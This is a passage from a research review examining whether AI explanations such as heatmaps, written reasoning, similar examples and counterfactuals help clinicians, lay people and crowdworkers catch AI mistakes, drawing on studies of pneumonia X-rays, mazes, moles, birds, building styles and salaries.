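If a heatmap shows that a model based its diagnosis on something irrelevant, a doctor should be able to discount the diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this idea that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. The researchers trained some models to be biased. One gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, sometimes entirely outside the lungs.

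The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. According to the news site McKnight's Senior Living, each participant saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with a biased model's. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

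| Predictions | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 64.0% |

Participants were 73.0% accurate without AI. These accuracy figures come from Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, except the 64.0%, which adds the 2.3-point improvement that the trade news site Healthcare Dive reports for heatmaps with the biased model. That improvement was not statistically significant. The biased predictions also made treatment choices worse. Live Science reports that participants chose correctly 55.1% of the time with those predictions and 70.3% without AI.

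The heatmaps neither protected participants from the biased predictions nor misled them further. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper critical of explanations, cites the 9.1 points that participants lost when they saw biased predictions with heatmaps. But participants lost 11.3 points when they saw the same predictions without heatmaps, so the heatmaps did not cause the loss.

These heatmaps resembled the inaccurate explanations of wrong diagnoses in the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, where text and map together helped people most. Here the participants had only the heatmap. An obviously irrelevant highlight helps only if the doctor knows it marks what influenced the model. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A written sentence such as "this prediction is based on bone density" might have made the mistake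 easier to catch.

### Different forms of written explanation

Readers also respond very differently depending on the kind of text. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short patient description. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

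| GPT-4's output | Average length | Right diagnosis given or ranked first | Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% of cases | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% of cases | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% of cases | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with factually correct explanations and the second is for wrong diagnoses with incorrect explanations. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a single diagnosis, but far more often when the wrong diagnosis came first in a list. The lists and the reasoning were of similar length, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference. A ranked list may make it seem that the AI has considered and rejected the alternatives.

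Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The acceptance rates don't support this, since radiologists who read the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis.

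The researchers first tried to account for this with a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning than with the single diagnosis (p = 0.016). But the reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all were wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with a single diagnosis.

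The rates for wrong advice have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. It made four when it gave its reasoning, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven at the top of its lists. Some of those seven may have been especially hard to recognise. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that the 6-point effect of text in the other experiments holds for writing in general.

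### Why trust ratings are weaker evidence than decisions

Many studies ask people which explanations they trust or find useful instead of measuring whether they catch mistakes. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about eight kinds of explanation for X-rays. On a scale from 1 to 5, a box combined with a written report scored highest for understandability (4.18), completeness (3.91), speed (3.82) and practical applicability (3.88). Heatmaps scored 2.73 for understandability, lower than no explanation (3.24).

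Participants also assessed one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation. Half trusted the wrong diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but even the favourite, a box with a report, led to 32% false and 20% partly false ones. Because each kind had only one wrong diagnosis, one difficult X-ray could explain the difference between heatmaps and the rest.

The ratings in this survey can't show which explanation misleads least, because people rate explanations without knowing whether they have just made a mistake. If a well-written report persuades a doctor to accept a false diagnosis, the doctor is likely to rate the report as clear and helpful. Familiarity can also raise a rating. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that reports may have scored well partly because radiologists use them every day.

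Kayser and colleagues measured both opinions and decisions. Participants ranked text-only explanations highest on average, with 78% placing them first or second, and also rated them the most useful when judging individual images. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants made the most mistakes with text. Those who agreed with a wrong suggestion tended to rate the explanation as more useful when its facts were accurate, although those facts may have helped persuade them. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since participants gave higher ratings on average when their own answer was right.

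Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found a similar gap between trust and accuracy in an experiment with 22 general practitioners diagnosing lung conditions. The doctors trusted and liked highlighted text more than decision trees, flowcharts or tables. The format made no significant difference to how accurate they were, but they were right in more than 95% of cases even with the less reliable version of the AI, so a better format could hardly have raised their accuracy.

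### What reviews of clinical studies found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinical decision-makers. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. The review does not report these results separately for written and visual explanations.

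It also lists three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. One is the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues also include among the five with better performance. That experiment compared two types of explanation, boxes and similar past cases, and had no group without explanations. According to RSNA, it found no evidence that the type of explanation affected accuracy when the AI was wrong. Without this experiment, four studies would show better performance, six no change and two worse performance, and only two would show more acceptance of wrong advice.

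A second review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), is more optimistic. It covered 51 imaging studies, about two thirds of which had ten or fewer clinicians. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit. But some of those compared using AI with explanations to using no AI. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The review counts this as a benefit, although most of the gain came from the predictions and the heatmaps did not add a significant improvement.

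The same review found much less reassuring results on safety. Clinicians' trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two reported a benefit, two harm, one mixed results and one no effect. Both studies that reported a benefit used designs meant to prevent automatic acceptance, such as contrasting explanations. In one of the two that reported harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong AI classifications.

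Ud Din and colleagues say little about text, because most of the studies they counted used heatmaps and similar methods. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods in their count, 45 were gradient-based, the type that produces most heatmaps, and they had no category for free written explanations. Direct evidence comparing written explanations with highlights therefore still comes mainly from the X-ray and tutoring experiments.

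### Text quality, highlight accuracy and agreement

Those two experiments compared particular texts with particular highlights, and neither separated the effect of the format from the quality of the examples. In the X-ray study, radiologists generally rated saliency maps as more factually correct than texts. Kayser and colleagues warn that these ratings are not comparable, because texts contain more specific claims and so have more chances to be right or wrong. Texts can also direct the reader's attention to a location, which researchers usually associate with highlights, and part of their effect may come from this.

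The maps may have misled people less because they were hard to read. Kayser and colleagues' model divided each X-ray into a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, so its saliency maps could not outline a small abnormality. A neat box might be more convincing. The physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's survey rated boxes as much easier to understand than heatmaps, and in Prinster and colleagues' experiment, boxes led participants to agree with wrong advice faster. Together, these results are a reason not to extend the finding about saliency maps to every highlight, though neither shows that people accept more mistakes with boxes than with heatmaps.

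Counting only accepted wrong verdicts would also miss the harm in the chocolate experiments, where misplaced boxes led people to reject correct ones.

No experiment described here varied whether the text and the highlights agreed. In the X-ray and tutoring studies, the same model produced both, so a mistake in one would often have appeared in the other. Chen and colleagues write that people are more likely to question an AI when its text and highlights conflict, but they did not test this.

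A better experiment would start with a single wrong diagnosis, such as an X-ray of heart failure that the AI labels as pneumonia. Participants would first give their own diagnosis. Some would then read a detailed, accurate description of a shadow in the right lung, and others a vague or inaccurate one. The image would have a highlight on that shadow, a highlight on an unrelated area or no highlight. If people rejected the diagnosis more often only when the highlight contradicted the text, that would be good evidence that they were comparing the two. If they rejected it just as often when the two matched, the highlight was probably just lowering their opinion of the AI, and they would reject more of its correct diagnoses as well.

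## Whether the user is able to check the explanation

An explanation can expose a wrong diagnosis only if someone compares it with the case. People may skip that comparison because it takes too much effort, as a tired radiologist could. They may also make the comparison but miss the mistake because they don't know enough, which is often true of someone photographing a mole at home. Researchers have studied the problem of effort using mazes, and the problem of knowledge using photographs of skin conditions and birds.

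### Effort and reward

Vasconcelos et al. argue that people choose to over-rely on AI, though perhaps not consciously. Someone who receives AI advice can work out the answer alone, check the advice or accept it. Checking lowers the risk of a mistake but takes time and concentration, whereas accepting takes almost no effort. An explanation changes this choice only if it makes checking much easier.

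The argument can be put as a rough formula, although the paper does not state one. Checking is worthwhile when:

**chance that the AI is wrong × value of avoiding the mistake > effort of checking**

Suppose the AI is wrong in one case out of five and each right answer earns 50 cents. A check that always leads to the right answer is then worth 10 cents per case on average. If a right answer earns one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, which is too little for most people to study a large maze.

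On this account, explanations should make no difference when people can easily check the answer without them, or when checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing an estimate for each ingredient. Checking those numbers is about as hard as estimating the total for the meal.

### Five experiments with mazes

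The researchers tested the argument on 731 crowdworkers. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the true one with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50.

Some people saw only the exit the AI chose, while others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully could find the mistake. Finding it ruled out one exit but left three others, so people still had to work out which was right.

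Participants were told whether their answers were right during practice but not during the main test. They answered each maze once, after seeing the AI's choice, so the measure of over-reliance includes mistakes they would have made without the AI. Someone guessing at random would pick the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time.

| Maze | Comparison | Estimated difference in over-reliance | 95% interval |
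|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | AI's exit alone vs highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | AI's exit alone vs highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | AI's exit alone vs highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Written steps vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Written steps vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard | Reward of 1 cent vs 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

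A positive number means more over-reliance in the first condition than in the second, and an interval that includes zero means there may be no difference. The statistical model's estimates seem to be in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a person accepts a wrong exit. If so, an estimate of 1.74 could mean, for example, that people accept 50% of the wrong exits in the first condition and about 15% in the second.

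The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes, where it also made people more accurate. Written steps did no better than showing only the exit the AI chose, in mazes of any size. This is good evidence that effort matters, because the written steps and the highlight described the same path and differed mainly in how hard they were to follow.

The comparison of rewards comes from a separate experiment in which 114 people solved hard mazes for both one cent and 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was higher. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in this experiment too.

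In another experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes even easier to see. Sixteen people saw a highlighted path that stopped where the AI had crossed a wall, while 15 others saw the path continue in blue from that point. Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong exit. However, blue appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it worked as an error signal. If software could detect such mistakes in a real diagnosis, it could correct or withhold the diagnosis instead of explaining it.

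A final experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants chose between solving a maze with the AI's exit alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which the person valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents) for a highlighted path than for written steps.

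### Failures that effort does and does not explain

Vasconcelos et al. use their account to reinterpret the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations helped people no more than the AI's answer and confidence alone. They suggest that people could easily judge the beer and book reviews without help, whereas the arguments about law school questions were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but nobody measured the effort involved. Researchers who estimate effort only after seeing the results can attribute any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard.

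The researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would reduce over-reliance in the medium mazes. When they found no clear reduction, they suggested that these mazes might not have been hard enough. Yet people in the final experiment paid more for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, so it probably saved them some effort. The estimate for medium mazes is in the predicted direction, and a larger experiment might have confirmed the reduction. The researchers also expected people who enjoy hard thinking to respond differently to explanations in the hard mazes, but found no clear evidence of this.

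Explanations that increase over-reliance are harder to account for. If an explanation takes too much effort to check, people should ignore it and accept as many mistakes as they would without it, as happened with the written steps in the mazes. But in the tutoring experiment, written reasons made people accept more wrong verdicts, and medical students gave less weight to the right diagnosis when GPT-4o explained a wrong one.

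A written reason might make the AI seem more accurate, so checking seems less worthwhile. This would be consistent with the account, because its formula includes the chance that the AI is wrong. But the explanation would then increase over-reliance by persuading people, without changing the effort of checking. Vasconcelos et al. tried to limit the influence of trust by not telling participants how accurate the AI was and by calling its answers "suggestions". Their results show that effort matters under those conditions, but not whether it matters more than trust.

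Maze tasks also suit explanations because the explanation can prove the answer. If a path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right. A written description of a shadow on an X-ray can be accurate while the diagnosis is wrong, because several diseases can cause a similar shadow. Users could also quickly check the highlighted bar in a mould of chocolate, but this did not show whether the other 80 bars were intact. Vasconcelos et al. acknowledge that they tested only perfect explanations and that ordinary image highlights, unlike their paths, give incomplete information about a model.

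To test the account more strictly, researchers could time how long people take to check a set of explanations when told to, then let other participants decide whether to check the same explanations. It would count against the account if conclusive explanations that were quick to check failed to reduce over-reliance on hard cases, even with a good reward for accuracy. If people checked the explanations but accepted just as many mistakes, the more likely reason would be that they didn't know enough to recognise the mistakes.

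### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. One group saw only the AI's verdict and confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a text explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed compared with working alone.

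| What the person saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation was associated with larger gains when the AI was right and larger losses when it was wrong, which is what we would expect if explanations mainly persuade. The text explanation had the largest effect in both directions. However, the difference in harm between it and the plain verdict was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035), and each person saw only two wrong verdicts.

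Compared with the plain verdict, the text explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the text improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases (6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 4.8)). The AI in the experiment was right in 83% of cases, so lay people were most accurate overall with the text, even though it also lowered their accuracy the most when the AI was wrong.

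The text rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Anyone could have confirmed from the photograph that the mole was uneven. An uneven shape is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can have one too. A lay person who checked the sentence would have found support for the wrong diagnosis, so making it easier to check would not have helped.

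People also seemed to have trouble telling good text from bad. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poorly, people did 11.7 points better with the text than with a heatmap. People still found the poor text persuasive, which helped because the diagnosis was right. The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so other prompts or newer models might have different effects.

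### Whether physicians caught the mistakes

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. For each photograph, they listed up to three possible diagnoses in order, and the photographs showed many different skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes.

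In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes the difference between clinicians and lay people to how they use an explanation. Clinicians start with their own diagnosis and check the AI's output against what they have learned. Lay people may have no opinion until they read the explanation, and then base their opinion on it.

This could well be true, but stable accuracy is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Suppose 100 physicians look at a photograph that the AI has misdiagnosed, and 12 are right on their own. Even if all 100 then adopt the AI's diagnosis, accuracy falls by only 12 points, because the other 88 just swap one wrong diagnosis for another. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses would be a better test.

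With AI, physicians listed the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases and somewhere among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Many therefore seem to have been cautious, keeping their own diagnosis first and adding the AI's below it. That could protect a patient when the AI is wrong, but it also means they often ranked a wrong diagnosis above the AI's right one.

The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer comparison than lay people looking at moles. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. However, part of this evidence depends on a questionable measure, which labels people "deferential" if they were right on some of the cases where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. Someone who doesn't recognise the disease can get this label without following the AI.

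Deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues warn that the people who most need help may also be the easiest to mislead. But the definition of deference may have produced part of the difference in accuracy, because people who are bad at the task will more often be wrong when the AI is wrong, even if they ignore it.

Zewe reports that physicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the language model's text, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The 153 physicians were divided among four kinds of explanation and two orders of presentation, with about 19 in each group.

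Physicians' knowledge may protect them less if they see the AI's output before giving their own answer. Half of the participants answered first, and half saw the output first. Among physicians who read the language model's text, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the output first, a difference of about four people in groups of this size. Averaged over all cases, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy for lay people or physicians.

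In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that explained advice helped physicians who were not specialists in the task. All the advice was correct, so the result doesn't show whether these physicians would have noticed a mistake.

### Wrong explanations of birds

A person who knows the subject might still be misled by an explanation that fits the AI's wrong answer. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* by varying the correctness of the explanation separately from that of the advice. They recruited 136 people, mainly through birding and conservation groups and among workers in related fields. Based on a short identification test, 83 counted as experts, with an average score of 84%, and 53 as non-experts, with an average of 39%.

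Each person then identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong on six of them. The AI explained its advice to 69 people with a sentence describing the bird, and to the other 67 with the three pictures its model rated most similar. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even when that was the wrong species. Each person saw correct explanations for half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. In one mismatch, the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler but showed pictures of three other species.

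The people who saw pictures gave these results:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice, matching pictures | 56% | 91% |
| Switched to right advice, mismatched pictures | 40% | 65% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice, matching pictures | 29% | 4% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice, mismatched pictures | 57% | 6% |

When the AI was wrong, experts kept their own right answer about twice as often if the pictures did not match the AI's advice (p < 0.001). Three pictures of the species the AI had named probably made a wrong answer look well supported, while mismatched pictures gave experts a reason to doubt it. Mismatched pictures also seem to have led experts to reject some right advice, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.10).

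Some of the mismatched pictures may have helped more directly, by showing the right species. The AI labelled one Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three pictures in its explanation showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation counted as incorrect because it didn't match the AI's answer. The matching and mismatched explanations also came with different birds, chosen from about ten examples of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to the birds.

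Written descriptions had much less effect. Experts kept a right answer against wrong advice 49% of the time with one kind of description and 40% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.41). Non-experts switched to right advice 89% of the time when the description was correct and 86% when it was not. A non-expert may not know that a cerulean warbler has no grey head, and so cannot use that mistake in a description to judge the advice.

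Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, from "definitely" and "clearly" to "might be" and "appears to be". For the written explanations, they report that tone had no significant effect on either kind of reliance.

### What non-experts had to lose

Non-experts had hardly any right answers to keep when the AI's advice was wrong, so the rates of 4% and 6% are weak evidence that they almost never resisted it. Spitzer and colleagues' 2025 report on the same experiment gives each group's final score and improvement, and subtracting the improvement from the final score shows how people did alone.

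| Group | Right alone | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, pictures | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, pictures | 8.3% | 43.0% |

On their own, the non-experts gave only about 46 right answers out of 636, and the AI was also right on some of those birds. With so few right answers, rates as low as 4% and 6% are possible only if the researchers counted people who had no right answer to keep as having kept none. The non-experts' rates therefore seem to reflect their lack of knowledge as well as their willingness to follow the AI.

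Following the AI made sense for non-experts, because it was right on half of the birds and they were right on about one in 14. Experts could contribute more, and with the AI's help they did better than either they or the AI did alone.

The researchers chose the bird pictures so that the AI would be wrong on half of them. On the larger set they chose from, it was right 86% of the time. If experts doubted an AI that accurate as often as they did in the experiment, they might score lower than if they accepted all its advice.

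Besides expertise, Spitzer and colleagues asked participants whether they preferred to process information as words or as images. Among readers of written descriptions, those with a verbal preference did 12.5 points worse when the descriptions were incorrect. This may mean that the performance of people who pay more attention to text suffers more when the text is wrong. The result comes from a small subgroup in a study with 18 hypotheses, so it is only a suggestion for further research.

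### What makes a mistake noticeable

To notice an AI's mistake, a person needs an expectation that its output can contradict. Spitzer and colleagues describe a 2023 think-aloud study by Valerie Chen and others, in which people voiced their reasoning while using AI advice. Participants drew on intuitions about the outcome, the features that should matter, and the AI's limitations.

A dermatologist looking at a photograph of a mole might recognise it as harmless before reading the AI's verdict. They might also know that an uneven shape is weak evidence for cancer, or suspect that the AI has trouble with an unusual case. Lay people often lack the first two kinds of intuition, so they have nothing to check a plausible sentence about the mole's shape against. In the satellite experiment, by contrast, the person who returned to their first answer after reading the causal explanation could compare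 the explanation with a judgement they had already made.

Chen and colleagues found that feature-based explanations led to over-reliance, while example-based explanations improved people's decisions. The bird study suggests that this benefit depends on which examples the AI shows. Its software looked for similar pictures of any species, so the examples could conflict with the AI's answer and give experts a reason to doubt it. The software in the skin study retrieved only images with the same label as the AI's verdict (all melanomas if the verdict was melanoma), so the examples could not conflict with it.

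Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar images because these encourage comparison, but their results give little support for this. When the AI was wrong, lay people lost 17.0 points with similar images and 14.6 with the plain verdict. Including images with other labels might help, but only if people can see which ones resemble the mole. The non-experts in the bird study could make little use of conflicting labels to reject wrong advice, although they had few chances to do so.

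Teaching users the AI's limitations may be easier than teaching them dermatology. Xu and colleagues looked at the photographs on which people and the AI differed most. The AI tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A short warning about the cases the AI handles less well could help users decide when to check more carefully or ask a doctor, but the researchers did not test one.

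Another option is to have someone who already has the knowledge do the checking. In some organisations that use an AI tool to identify animals in wildlife photographs, junior biologists work with the AI and then ask a senior colleague to review the result. Spitzer and colleagues learned this from informal conversations with the team behind the tool, and there are no figures on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer and the junior biologist's agreement before looking at the photograph could also be misled.

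## How explanations change what people believe about causes

People need knowledge to catch an AI's mistakes, and working with the AI can change that knowledge. A relief worker who reads fifty explanations of flood damage may start looking for standing water when grading houses alone. Whether this habit helps or harms the grading depends on how well standing water indicates damage. Morrison and colleagues raised this possibility after their satellite experiment but did not test it.

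People can adopt a new belief without changing their decisions. The relief worker might become convinced that floodwater weakens walls but still grade every house as before, or reject the AI's advice just as often. Experiments on beliefs, choices and reliance therefore measure different things. Some of the most relevant experiments did not involve AI, because the researchers were studying how people use causal information from any source.

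### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people retain from an AI's explanations once they work alone. In the study, 160 Americans sorted photographs of buildings into three similar styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. They read a description of each style and judged six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, and finally six new ones alone. The language model GPT-4o provided the help. Its answers were always right, but one group saw wrong explanations for them.

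The photographs did not reveal the errors in these explanations, because every feature mentioned was visible. The explanations instead linked a feature to the wrong style. For example, the AI might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but justify this with a feature typical of Art Deco. Participants could reopen the descriptions of the styles to check.

At the end, participants described and explained each style in their own words, and ChatGPT scored their answers against the correct features. Each group had 40 people. The "before" scores below are each group's final score minus its reported improvement.

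| Help with the 12 buildings | Right before, alone | Right with help | Right after, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| AI's answer and right explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| AI's answer and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations cause a "misinformation effect". The term comes from memory research, where it means that false information can distort a person's memory of an event. They use it to mean that a wrong explanation distorts what people learn about a task, even when the AI's answer is right.

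The descriptions of the styles offer some support for this. People who had read wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). They also scored lower than people with right explanations (p = 0.104) and people without AI (p = 0.241), but those differences could be due to chance. These were one-sided tests, which tested only for harm, and a two-sided test would raise the first p-value to about 0.09.

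The evidence that people became worse at the task itself is weaker. After the AI was gone, the group with wrong explanations scored 9.2 points below the group with right ones, or about half a building per person (p = 0.085). But the groups already differed by 6.7 points before anyone saw the AI. They improved by similar amounts, 11.2 points with wrong explanations and 13.7 with right ones, and people who saw wrong explanations still scored 12 points higher than people who never had an AI.

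The article's abstract nevertheless reports impaired "procedural knowledge", meaning the ability to do the task alone. This claim rests partly on how far scores fell once the AI was removed: 22.7 points in the group with wrong explanations, compared with 9.6 in the group without AI. However, the AI had always given the right answer, so scores would have fallen even if people had forgotten nothing. People who had seen the AI's answers without explanations lost almost as much, 22.5 points. The preprint by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), also called *Don't be Fooled*, treated the p-value of 0.085 as support for the hypothesis that wrong explanations lower later performance, but the published article says that the data do not support it.

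Wrong explanations may still leave people with a wrong idea of what defines a style, even if they learn to name it correctly. This might not matter until they meet an unusual building. The study took about 15 minutes, so it can't show how long such ideas last. Everyone in the group saw only wrong explanations, whereas a real system would mix right and wrong ones, and people might notice that they conflict.

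### Mistaking the prediction for the world

Some accurate explanations can lead people to false beliefs about causes. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the AI's output. For example, an AI that predicts salaries might put someone in a higher bracket if that person rented a penthouse. This can be true of the AI because well-paid people rent penthouses, but renting one won't raise anyone's pay. *FADO* (2026), a paper on a new method of causal analysis, similarly distinguishes the features a model uses from the features worth changing.

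In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people confuse what would change an AI's prediction with what would change the real outcome. Their 93 participants read about a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. One group read nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned this too, and also saw a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

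The factors ranged from plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, to likely effects of one, such as expensive clothes and haircuts. For each factor, participants answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

- **Expectation**: whether they would expect people with an office plant, for example, to earn more
- **Confidence**: how sure they were of that answer
- **Action**: whether they would recommend that Tom get an office plant in the hope of earning more

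The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend the changes than the prediction alone did (p < 0.001). They did not significantly change people's expectations (p = 0.36), which had already risen when people learned that the AI used these factors. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have made people more inclined to believe that an office plant could help them get a high salary, without convincing them that it was a better sign of one.

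The effect was small. Differences between groups accounted for about 3% of the variation. The effect did not clearly appear for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first and added a note for half of them. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note said that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that the explanations described those correlations, not the actual causes of a higher salary. The note reduced their willingness to recommend the changes (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction.

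The note only partly corrected this. In the second experiment, the prediction alone also made people more willing to recommend the changes, and the note did not significantly reduce that effect. People who read both the counterfactuals and the note therefore still recommended the changes more strongly than people who read a similar note but nothing about AI (p = 0.002).

The action question is also an indirect measure of belief. In the story, the participant finds the AI while looking for ways to help Tom, so some may have taken the counterfactuals as suggestions they were supposed to pass on. The experiments provide no evidence about reliance, because the AI and its explanations were invented and nobody had to decide whether to accept its prediction. *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, a 2026 study, did measure reliance. It found that people relied on an AI more when counterfactuals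 gave a range of values than when they had no explanation, but it found no significant increase when counterfactuals gave a single value.

Professionals can make the same mistake as Tom's friends. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) examines methods that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Reading those scores as causal effects is a "pervasive failure", according to the paper, which gives examples from published research.

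In medicine, the mistake could affect treatment. An accurate counterfactual explanation of the biased model that Jabbour and colleagues tested might be that it would have given a lower probability of pneumonia if the patient's bones had been denser. A doctor who took this as a fact about pneumonia, rather than about the model, would be misled.

### Filling the gaps in an explanation

People also draw conclusions about the AI itself that its explanations do not support. *Explanation Navigator* interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants usually understood what an explanation contained, but when asked about something it left out, they rarely said they couldn't tell.

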